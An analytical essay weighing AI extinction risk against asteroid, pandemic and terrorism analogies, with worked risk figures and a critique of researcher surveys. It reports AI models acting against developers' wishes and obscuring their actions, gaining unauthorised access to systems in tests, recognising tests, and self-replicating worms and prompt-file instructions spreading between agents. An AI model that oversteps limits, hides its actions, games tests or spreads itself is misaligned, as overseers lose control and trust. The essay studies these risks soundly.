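Terrorists choose attacks to achieve their aims. It is far from clear that present AI systems are opponents in this sense. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. It also judged that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But Anthropic had seen the model act against its developers' wishes in order to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively obscured what they were doing.

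This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it covers only one model. Still, the behaviour it describes falls short of deliberate opposition. A system that breaks a rule to finish a task may do so in one setting and not in another, and it may have no goal beyond the task.

Many AI failures are ordinary accidents. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) lists fabricated information, faulty code and misleading medical advice. These can happen without anyone outwitting a defender, and standard ways of estimating risk suit them well. A hospital can check a thousand pieces of advice, count the errors and estimate how many to expect next month. Its checking is unlikely to make the errors move elsewhere.

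Some incidents are partly accidental. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. A checklist could prevent that mistake, and the incident isn't evidence that the models were trying to escape. But the mistake would have mattered much less if the software being tested could not break into anything.

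In a conversation recorded in January 2025, Gowers made a broader objection, that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts his arguments from that time among the first ones people think of, which already have well-known replies. One possible reply is that a system can respond to its opponents without wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program probably doesn't want to win, but it will usually capture a queen that a player leaves undefended. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI would set out to harm people than to ignore how it reacts to defences.

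Defenders adapt as well. The National Academies chapter argues that better defences force terrorists to spread their efforts over more kinds of attack, which gives the authorities more chances to catch them. A company that discovers a new kind of misuse can often change its model for every customer at once, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. No software update will help if the problem is a rival's restraint or carelessness. Learning from attacks also protects much better against frequent small ones than against a single catastrophe.

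### Adapting without a plan

Pathogens fall between asteroids and terrorists because they adapt without planning. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply, so the population can become more resistant without any bacterium intending it. A drug's past success rate can therefore overstate its future one, as with a defence against terrorists. But unlike terrorists, bacteria can't study next year's drug and prepare for it, or hold back until doctors stop watching.

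Independent layers of defence can therefore work very well against them. Suppose that 1 bacterium in 100 million resists one drug, and 1 in 100 million resists another because of an unrelated mutation. Only 1 in 10 million billion should resist both. A patient with a billion bacteria will almost certainly have none that resist both, so giving the drugs together should kill all the bacteria. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

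Giving the same drugs one after the other could fail. About ten of the billion bacteria would survive the first drug. If the survivors multiplied to a billion before the patient took the second, about ten of their descendants would resist both. The bacteria would have got past the two defences one at a time, much as an attacker willing to wait would, but without understanding either one.

AI training may produce a similar effect. Developers reinforce behaviour that scores well and discourage behaviour that scores badly. If they keep correcting whatever a safety test catches and then rerun the same test, they may end up with a system that passes but still has the underlying fault. This could happen without anyone intending it or the system planning it. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests entirely separate from training, so that they don't select for good results on those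 tests.

Unlike a bacterium, a system that reasons about whether it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 sometimes did, can respond to a test it has never encountered. Keeping a test out of training does not stop the system from recognising it. For such systems, developers also need evidence that does not depend on the system believing it is unobserved, such as an examination of its internal workings or a limit on what it can reach if it misbehaves.

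## Is a pandemic a better comparison than an asteroid?

Pathogens are more like AI than asteroids are because they adapt to drugs, though without planning to. They share other features with some AI dangers. A virus spreads by copying itself, and software can too. Each copy can make more copies, so a short delay in responding can greatly increase the harm. The death toll depends heavily on how people behave once an outbreak has begun. Small outbreaks are also common, which gives governments some practice before a large one. Small asteroids are common too, but most burn up without anyone having to respond.

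### What a two-week delay costs

Suppose that 1,000 people have caught a new disease and that the number doubles every three days. In two weeks it doubles about 4.7 times, so cases multiply by

2^(14/3) ≈ 25.

A health department that can trace the contacts of 5,000 patients could cope with 1,000 cases today, but not with the 25,000 it would face in two weeks. It may not realise how little time it has, because if infections take ten days to appear in the official figures, those figures show only about a tenth of the true number. Early action also tends to look excessive, because 96% of those 25,000 cases haven't happened yet.

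A short delay matters less for an asteroid due in ten years. The push needed to deflect it is roughly inversely proportional to the time left, so waiting two weeks increases the required push by about 0.4%.

AI capabilities fall somewhere between a pandemic and an asteroid. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows 9% during a two-week delay and 25-fold in about 17 months, which is slower than an epidemic spreads but fast compared with how quickly legislatures act.

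Brookings objected in 2025 that examples of exponential growth mislead people about AI. In one of them, somebody fills Lake Michigan by doubling the amount of water added every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing in the lake, after 80 years there are 40 feet of water, and five years later it is full. Brookings argued that growth in a finite system has to stop, and that AI's rapid improvement already seemed to be stopping. METR's figures have since overturned the claim that improvement was stopping. Growth in a finite system does have to stop, but this is true of epidemics as well, and the limit can come too late to help. If a computer worm starts on 100 machines, doubles every three days and can infect 10 million, it will have reached about half of them after 50 days.

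If AI keeps speeding up its own development, progress could compound as an epidemic does. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the company's June 2026 warning that AI systems may soon design and build their own successors. But this progress wouldn't spread from place to place, so the only equivalent of quarantine would be slowing the research.

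### Software that spreads by itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help, and it doesn't need AI. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, about a worm known as Shai-Hulud that had compromised more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software. The worm searched infected machines for passwords and access keys, and automatically published more infected packages. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, tracked two more campaigns in April 2026, one of which had the name Shai-Hulud in its code.

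AI could make worms more adaptable. An ordinary worm fails on a machine that its author did not anticipate, whereas an AI agent can try something else. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes researchers who found that when one copy of their experimental worm failed to get into a machine, other copies tried new approaches. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

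The most detailed tests come from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small AI models could spread across cheap household devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split a freely available model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. They also put a worm on one of eight simulated devices and tasked it with setting up a working model on each of the others. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but could not combine them. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

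Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch it off.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. The lack of passwords is the most damaging objection, because breaking in is often the hard part. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which AI agents exploited a flaw and copied a model to another machine, but that was on a cluster of powerful processors. The objection about instructions matters less. It counts against the idea that a model would decide to spread on its own, but a criminal would also tell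 a worm to spread.

The largest models are much harder to copy. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought self-replication was not currently feasible for a system as powerful as Claude Mythos, because of the resources it needs. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would also attract attention.

An attacker can avoid that problem by taking over models that are already running. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported in October on a malicious agent that searched for exposed AI models and recruited them into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Text can also spread between agents. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which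 harmful instructions passed between agents through files the agents keep and reread.

A few AI processes grow roughly as an epidemic does, or soon could. Most are computer attacks, and in the documented ones people have lost money and had data stolen. The main fears in arguments about extinction, such as a powerful system in a data centre that its owners can no longer control, don't depend on this kind of growth, although such a system would be harder to stop if it copied itself.

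### How often large epidemics happen

Epidemics also have a longer record than AI does. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They excluded later years because they wanted to measure how diseases behave without vaccines and effective treatments, which helped to end many later epidemics. They had death tolls for 182 of the epidemics. For another 108 they knew only that fewer than 10,000 people had died, and for the remaining 105 they had dates but no toll.

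To compare epidemics from different centuries, they divided the number of deaths by the length of the epidemic and the world's population at the time. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people over three years, when there were just under 1.9 billion people alive. Its intensity was therefore

32 million / (3 × 1.87 billion) ≈ 0.0057,

or 5.7 deaths per thousand people a year.

More intense epidemics are rarer, but their probability falls slowly. Across the upper part of the range, the chance that an epidemic exceeds an intensity i is roughly proportional to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic is only about five times less likely to exceed a threshold ten times as high. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

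Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the largest epidemics. If the epidemics in each range are ten times as intense as those in the range below but only a fifth as common, each range contributes about twice as much to the average yearly death rate as the one below it. A government that plans only for a typical epidemic ignores most of the danger.

Marani and colleagues allowed the number of epidemics to change over time and found that it varied ninefold. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would be expected once every 91 years at the rate of epidemics at that time, and once every 400 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. But environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases, and if new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall from 400 years to 127.

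Marani and colleagues' best-known figure is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, which they take to be 100 years. It is easy to misread because it is for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19's recorded intensity by mid-2021, 0.33 deaths per thousand people a year. An epidemic at least as intense as the recorded one should happen about every 59 years, which makes the lifetime chance 82%. They chose the factor of eight because modelling suggested that without lockdowns and other measures, some countries might have had up to eight times as many deaths. Applying it to the whole world is a rough guess, but it shows how much the harm from the same virus can depend on human behaviour.

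Estimates of epidemic frequency also depend on what researchers count as one epidemic. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* gives 1,185 epidemic events between 1990 and 2019, or about 40 a year, with rising numbers in many poorer countries. Marani and colleagues' estimates imply fewer than one a year for recent decades, partly because they merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease into one epidemic, regardless of location.

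### Why 395 epidemics leave the worst case open

The curve Marani and colleagues fitted implies that only one or two of their 395 epidemics should have been as intense as the 1918 influenza. The record is long, but it contains very little data on the most intense epidemics, which matter most.

An epidemic that killed people at a rate of half of humanity per year would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. If the curve relating intensity to frequency continues unchanged, such an epidemic happens about once in 10,000 years. If the exponent is instead −2 for intensities above that of 1918, the interval is about three million years. The curve must bend somewhere, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, but nobody has data showing where. Humanity's long survival limits how often natural diseases could have killed everyone, but it is compatible with many that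 killed half.

Computer worms have a far shorter record, and luck has shaped it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, later the same year, did about $10 billion. They think a worst-case version of either attack could have cost around $100 billion, a possibility that a curve fitted to the actual losses would miss.

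Halstead and Righetti also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare, powerful exploits that such worms need. The median expert expected AI to provide that much help in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late. Diseases change too, but four centuries of epidemics include no change comparable to a jump of several years in ordinary attackers' abilities.

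### What people inferred from COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used it to question whether AI would be safer if it transformed the world gradually (*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, 2020). In the definition of slow takeoff she used, the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. People often assume that a slow takeoff is safer because societies could learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all of these opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

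Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the lessons did not carry over well to a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

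One reader replied that the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour would probably change little as systems became more powerful, so lessons from weak systems should still apply, whereas COVID-19 had brought many new problems. Others pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar problems, such as stocking masks, and the reader conceded that this weakened the argument. The reader's other two points were better. Most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick if they had years to respond to AI. People can also decline to deploy a dangerous AI system but have no say in whether a new virus appears.

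The first of these points depends on a sense of crisis. Governments acted in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up. As the reader acknowledged, a gradual change in AI might never produce such a moment. Two months of emergency action is weak evidence of what governments do when they have several years without an emergency. Their poor preparation for a coronavirus before 2020 is a closer parallel.

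New Zealand and Singapore handled the pandemic far better than most countries, and some AI companies may likewise be more careful than others. This is less reassuring for AI, because a careful company cannot protect its customers from a system that a careless rival has released, whereas New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its border while other countries failed.

Krakovna reviewed her essay after more of the pandemic had passed. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, although they knew that early lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning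 resembles an old one. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written when the crisis was ending, is based more broadly on how humanity usually responds to potential crises, which is a sensible precaution because COVID-19 is only one case.

### Would a warning event be enough?

Some people expect an alarming but survivable AI disaster to make governments act. For this to save us, the smaller disaster has to come before an unsurvivable one, people have to agree on what caused it, they have to respond to that cause, and their response has to still work on later, more capable systems. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41%.

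WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group of hackers had leaked in April 2017. WannaCry was a very clear warning, but many organisations had evidently still not protected themselves when NotPetya struck weeks later. On the estimates above, NotPetya did ten times as much damage.

People may also draw no lesson, or several conflicting ones. Krakovna wrote in her review that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, and that the possibility alone was a warning about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. She knew of no significant new effort to ban such experiments.

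AI has already produced some smaller warnings. In February 2025 a trial suggested that an unreleased Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by TIME, Anthropic's testers spent hours on the results and still weren't sure that the model was safe. The company delayed the release by ten days. This shows that a company will act on an ambiguous result, but that its response may be small when competitors are close behind.

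Governments can act quickly. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department, in June 2026, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. But it is hard to learn from an order when nobody outside government knows which danger it was meant to address.

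Other industries rely less on alarm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to the US nuclear regulator, which requires reports of many events that caused no harm. A fault that could have disabled a backup cooling system counts even if nobody needed the system at the time. For AI, people are still working out what should count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) set out to test proposed rules for raising the alarm against real incidents, and its authors knew of no earlier test. Without such rules, officials must decide whether an event is a warning while people are arguing about it, as they did in March 2020.

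A warning event would probably make a strong response more likely, but the prospect of one is a poor reason to postpone preparation. The countries that made the best use of the month's warning from China did so partly because they already had plans and equipment.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A virus has no plans, whereas an attacker with an AI worm can watch the defenders and change approach. Immunity is another difference. If each patient infects three others on average, an epidemic stops growing once two-thirds of people are immune, because each patient then infects only one. In general, the share needed is

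1 − 1/R,

where R is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune.

Repairing a software flaw does something similar for an ordinary worm, since a repaired machine can neither catch it nor pass it on. But an AI worm that finds a second flaw can infect the repaired machines again, and the calculation has to start over. Protection can also be far easier to provide than a vaccine. In the experiments that The Hacker News covered, a one-paragraph warning cut the spread of the "mind viruses" to almost nothing, though it might not work against text written to get around it.

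Import AI suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to act as white blood cells against hostile ones. But a white blood cell belongs to the body it patrols. A defensive agent that entered other people's computers without permission would also be an intruder, and a mistake in it could spread just as widely.

Unlike a virus, an AI system is a product with an owner, and a company can switch off its own model. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that AI's future is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics are. That is less true of models that people have already downloaded.

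The companies that sell AI and the people who use it will also resist restrictions on it. Hardly anyone wants to catch influenza, so people who oppose a quarantine usually object to the disruption it causes. AI spreads mainly because people find it useful and pay for it, and restrictions take away real benefits from people whom it has never harmed. A model that helps doctors and programmers may reach millions of users before anyone discovers a serious flaw. Rapid growth in its use could mean that it is working well, whereas growth in the number of cases in an epidemic is bad news in itself.

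### When AI helps to make a pandemic

The AI disaster people have in mind is sometimes a pandemic. Lazar and colleagues argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to cause any harm a rogue AI might, and much sooner. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that its models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that they did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security. An attacker needs more than knowledge, but the possibility that AI could help someone cause a pandemic makes it hard to separate AI risk from pandemic risk.

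Suppose that somebody puts the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 3% and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. Adding them gives 13%. But suppose both figures include the same 2%, for cases in which AI helps someone to make the pathogen. Ignoring the small chance of two separate catastrophes, the total is

3% + 10% − 2% = 11%.

It is clearer to list the cases separately, as 1% for engineered pandemics that don't involve AI, 2% for those that do, and 8% for other AI catastrophes.

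The same mistake can inflate the estimated benefit of a safeguard. If better checks on orders for synthetic DNA would prevent half of the AI-assisted pandemics, they would remove one percentage point of risk. A pandemic programme and an AI programme could each claim that point, and a finance minister who added up their claims would count it twice.

Removing AI's help would not necessarily remove the whole 2% either, because some attackers would succeed without it. If a quarter of them would, AI adds 1.5 percentage points, even though it played a part in all 2. A hospital preparing for an outbreak needs to consider the full 2%, since patients will need treatment whoever designed the virus. An AI company could prevent at most 1.5 percentage points of it by making its models refuse to help.

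## Does "we would act if it were an asteroid" show that we should act on AI?

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked readers to imagine that a large asteroid was heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably try to deflect it. He wrote that a recent survey showed that half of AI researchers gave AI the same chance of causing extinction, yet the most influential responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

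His title refers to a 2021 film in which a workable plan to save the Earth fails because of politicians, lobbyists and celebrity gossip. Most of the essay compares things people say about AI to excuses for ignoring an asteroid. For example, he says that complaining that talk of extinction distracts from bias and job losses is like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

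In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used an asteroid to make a narrower point. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* was his answer to people who thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

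Tegmark argues from two premises, that a serious chance of extinction calls for action and that experts see such a chance from AI. The asteroid comparison makes the first premise vivid but is no evidence for the second. Russell's example doesn't supply that evidence either, because his asteroid is certain to hit. It shows only that a distant danger can need early work.

Even that point applies only partly to AI. Engineers with fifty years' notice could measure the asteroid they would have to move. In 2019 nobody could examine the AI systems of 2026, so some early safety work was bound to go into designs that developers later dropped. But training researchers and setting up regulators takes years in both cases, which is probably the best reason to start early on AI.

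### How low should the bar be?

The philosopher Huw Price defends a version of the first premise in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this as familiar as "correlation is not causation", because he thought well-qualified people kept forgetting it.

The principle follows from comparing how bad two mistakes would be. Suppose the benefit of catching a heart attack in time is 100 times the burden of testing a patient. The test is worth doing whenever the probability of a heart attack is above 1%, so most of the patients tested will turn out to be fine. Now suppose a court thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. It should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Price takes the contrast between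 hospitals and courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas, but the numbers here are invented.

Price mainly criticized a June 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He replied that leading scientists in the field had raised the concern, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty such stakes require. He compared the editorial to the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

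Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk we should accept from AI. Airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as an upper bound for a technology that threatens the whole species. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell has proposed a stricter standard, under which developers would have to prove that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold. Russell says we might accept a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction, about the same as from an asteroid, whereas some chief executives put the risk from AI at around 1 in 10.

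Those two figures differ by a factor of ten million, but they may cover different periods. If the asteroid figure is yearly, like Russell's figure for nuclear meltdowns, it comes to about 1 in a million over a century, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 100,000, which is still enormous. But the risks people live with from flights and asteroids don't show how much risk from AI is acceptable. Passengers accept a small risk because they want to get somewhere, and people put up with the asteroid risk because they have no choice.

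Price's principle is convincing as a rule about what to investigate. Physicists followed it before switching on the Large Hadron Collider, when they checked whether the collider could destroy the Earth. The investigation cost very little compared with what was at stake.

The principle gives weaker support for drastic measures. A false alarm in the emergency room leads to one unnecessary test, but a false alarm that halted AI for decades would deprive people of whatever medicines and wealth AI would have produced in that time, and some people would die for lack of them. Price discusses at length the harm of wrongly dismissing a danger, but says much less about the harm of wrongly acting on one. He mostly asks people to take the risk seriously, which is less than Tegmark asks.

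### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

Tegmark links his claim to a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, it emailed about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, and AI Impacts put some questions only to randomly chosen groups of them.

One group estimated how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Only 162 people answered this question, so "half of AI researchers" means about 81 people. Tegmark also mentioned only extinction, though the question included futures in which people survive but are severely and permanently disempowered.

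Another group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause the same outcome, for any reason. Their median was 5%. The two medians make little sense together if we take them at face value, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the difference. Naming a particular cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and so raise the estimate.

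A much larger group divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. But 48% of these respondents gave it at least 10%, which is close to the half that Tegmark claims, and a quarter gave it no chance. His claim therefore fairly describes the people who answered, except that they were asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example.

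The more serious objection is that 83% of the researchers did not reply. Suppose that people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If they make up a share w of the whole field, their share of the replies is

2w / (2w + 1 − w).

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, they would make up half of the replies even if they were only a third of those invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would need to be only a quarter. The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers were tired of such surveys. The survey's name mentioned progress in AI and not its dangers, which should have limited the bias, but nobody knows by how much.

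In late 2023 the same project surveyed researchers from six leading conferences and journals, and offered them payment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. This time 2,778 people took part. The medians for the two questions about extinction or disempowerment were again 5% and 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The larger sample removes the worry about relying on 162 people, but the response rate was only 15%, so those who replied may still differ from those who didn't.

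For the newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's long-term capabilities and overall impact on society (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It also repeated a question from the panel's first survey in summer 2025. Repeated questions can show whether opinions are changing, which is harder to judge from the AI Impacts surveys because they did not follow a fixed panel. But a forecast of AI's overall impact is not a probability of extinction, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier medians.

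Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) makes a different objection, citing a University College London survey that asked researchers open questions. It argues that people will give a probability that AI causes extinction if you ask for one, but mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance if you ask what worries them. The article is a second-hand account from an anonymous website, so the 3% figure may be unreliable.

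The point about wording is still a good one, because a number that somebody gives only when asked may not be a settled belief. But it doesn't show that the higher figures are wrong. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation first, because misinformation is already happening. Similarly, few people would mention a house fire if asked what worries them, yet most insure against one. People's worries are poor evidence of the probabilities they would give.

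### What would astronomers have to disagree about?

The result of Tegmark's imaginary survey of astronomers would be strange, because astronomers who calculate an asteroid's path share the same observations and the same theory of gravity, so they should arrive at nearly the same probability. The centres that tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 investigated even slight differences between their results. If half of all astronomers said 10% or more and a quarter said zero, as the AI researchers did, the sensible response would be to look for the mistake.

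AI researchers have no shared measurement that could settle how great the risk is. Their answers depend on whether they think superhuman AI is possible, how hard it would be to control and how sensibly companies and governments would behave. Most of them are experts in building AI systems, which helps with some of these questions but hardly with others. The *Challenger* engineers, by contrast, had designed the part they said would fail. Price accepts that the link between the scientists and the danger is less direct for AI.

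But disagreement is not the same as reassurance. If half of a group gives at least 10%, the group's average must be at least

0.5 × 10% = 5%,

even if everybody else says zero. If the true share is a third, the average is at least 3.3%. In the extreme case, in which every researcher who failed to reply thinks there is no risk at all, 8.5% of the field gives at least 10%, and the average is still at least 0.85%.

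An outsider who trusts the researchers equally might reasonably adopt an average like this. These figures are all far above any threshold that Price or Russell would set. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that averaging guesses does not turn them into evidence. That objection matters for expensive measures, but it matters much less for deciding whether to investigate, because ignoring the researchers means relying on another guess, that the risk is very low.

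A weaker version of Tegmark's second premise therefore holds. A large minority of AI researchers, and perhaps half, see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably permanent. Their estimates are a good reason for everyone else to take the danger seriously, but they aren't comparable to a measured 10% chance of an asteroid impact, which would justify spending almost any sum immediately.

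### A danger that people are building

In June 2023, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio debated the existential threat from AI with Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell at the Munk Debates in Toronto. LeCun objected that people design AI and can decide not to build a system they cannot make safe. Lazar and colleagues had made a similar point a month earlier, and added that people should ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating "god-like AI" at all.

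If LeCun is right, preventing an AI catastrophe should be easier than deflecting an asteroid, since it requires no spacecraft or new physics, only that people refrain from building dangerous systems. But everyone able to build such a system has to refrain, whereas a single country could deflect an asteroid for all the others.

Suppose that ten countries each launch a mission, and that each mission has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

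1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%.

Now suppose that ten developers could each build a dangerous AI system, and that each has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Although the developers are much more reliable than the missions, the result is far worse. These chances would not really be independent, because one law or treaty could restrain several developers at once, and a rival's success could tempt several to abandon restraint. Having fewer developers would also help, since with three the figure is 73%.

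LeCun's argument also assumes that people will recognise a dangerous system before they build it. Many researchers who worry about AI doubt this. They fear that a system will seem safe in testing and prove uncontrollable later, when its owners already depend on it.

Developers also have a reason to carry on, because a dangerous AI system may be extremely profitable until something goes wrong. Tegmark argues that competition makes it hard for any company to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure, and that none can pause alone. His list of excuses includes "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", a parody of the argument that America must build superintelligence before China does. Nobody would say this about a real asteroid, which suggests that the asteroid comparison poorly represents the incentives of the people involved.

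Lazar and colleagues were suspicious of the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They thought these leaders were proposing rules that would strengthen their own companies, and warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They wrote that if the leaders really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

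A sincere company could reply that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take its place. This reply is convenient for the company, but it may also be true. Since sincere and cynical companies would both carry on, an outsider can hardly tell them apart by that alone. Support for binding rules that would cost the company money is better evidence of sincerity than a signature.

The comet in *Don't Look Up*, the film that gave Tegmark his title, was a satirical stand-in for climate change, a danger that people cause and some of them profit from. Climate change is in some ways a closer match for AI than an asteroid is. It also gives less reason for optimism, since agreement among scientists has not been enough to stop it.

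### An asteroid or an operation?

Nobody wants an asteroid to hit Earth, but people do want the benefits of AI. Russell argues that this is why the danger exists, since nobody would be trying to build human-level AI if it were useless. He says that people who point out the risks are no more against the benefits than nuclear safety engineers are against electricity. An accident can also destroy the benefits. Russell notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear power capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

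The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, now gives the benefits of superintelligence far more weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to having risky heart surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases.

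His simplest model gives the average living person another 40 years without superintelligence. If a successful system kept everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the system kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

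If the system would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then considers the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, just as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In one version of his model, people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 2.6 years. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best time is after 11.3 years. If it stays at 50%, the best choice is never to launch.

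Many readers took the 97% as the risk Bostrom would accept. In the discussion of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he denied this and said that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises. The analysis also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this choice and says he doesn't regard it as the correct view overall.

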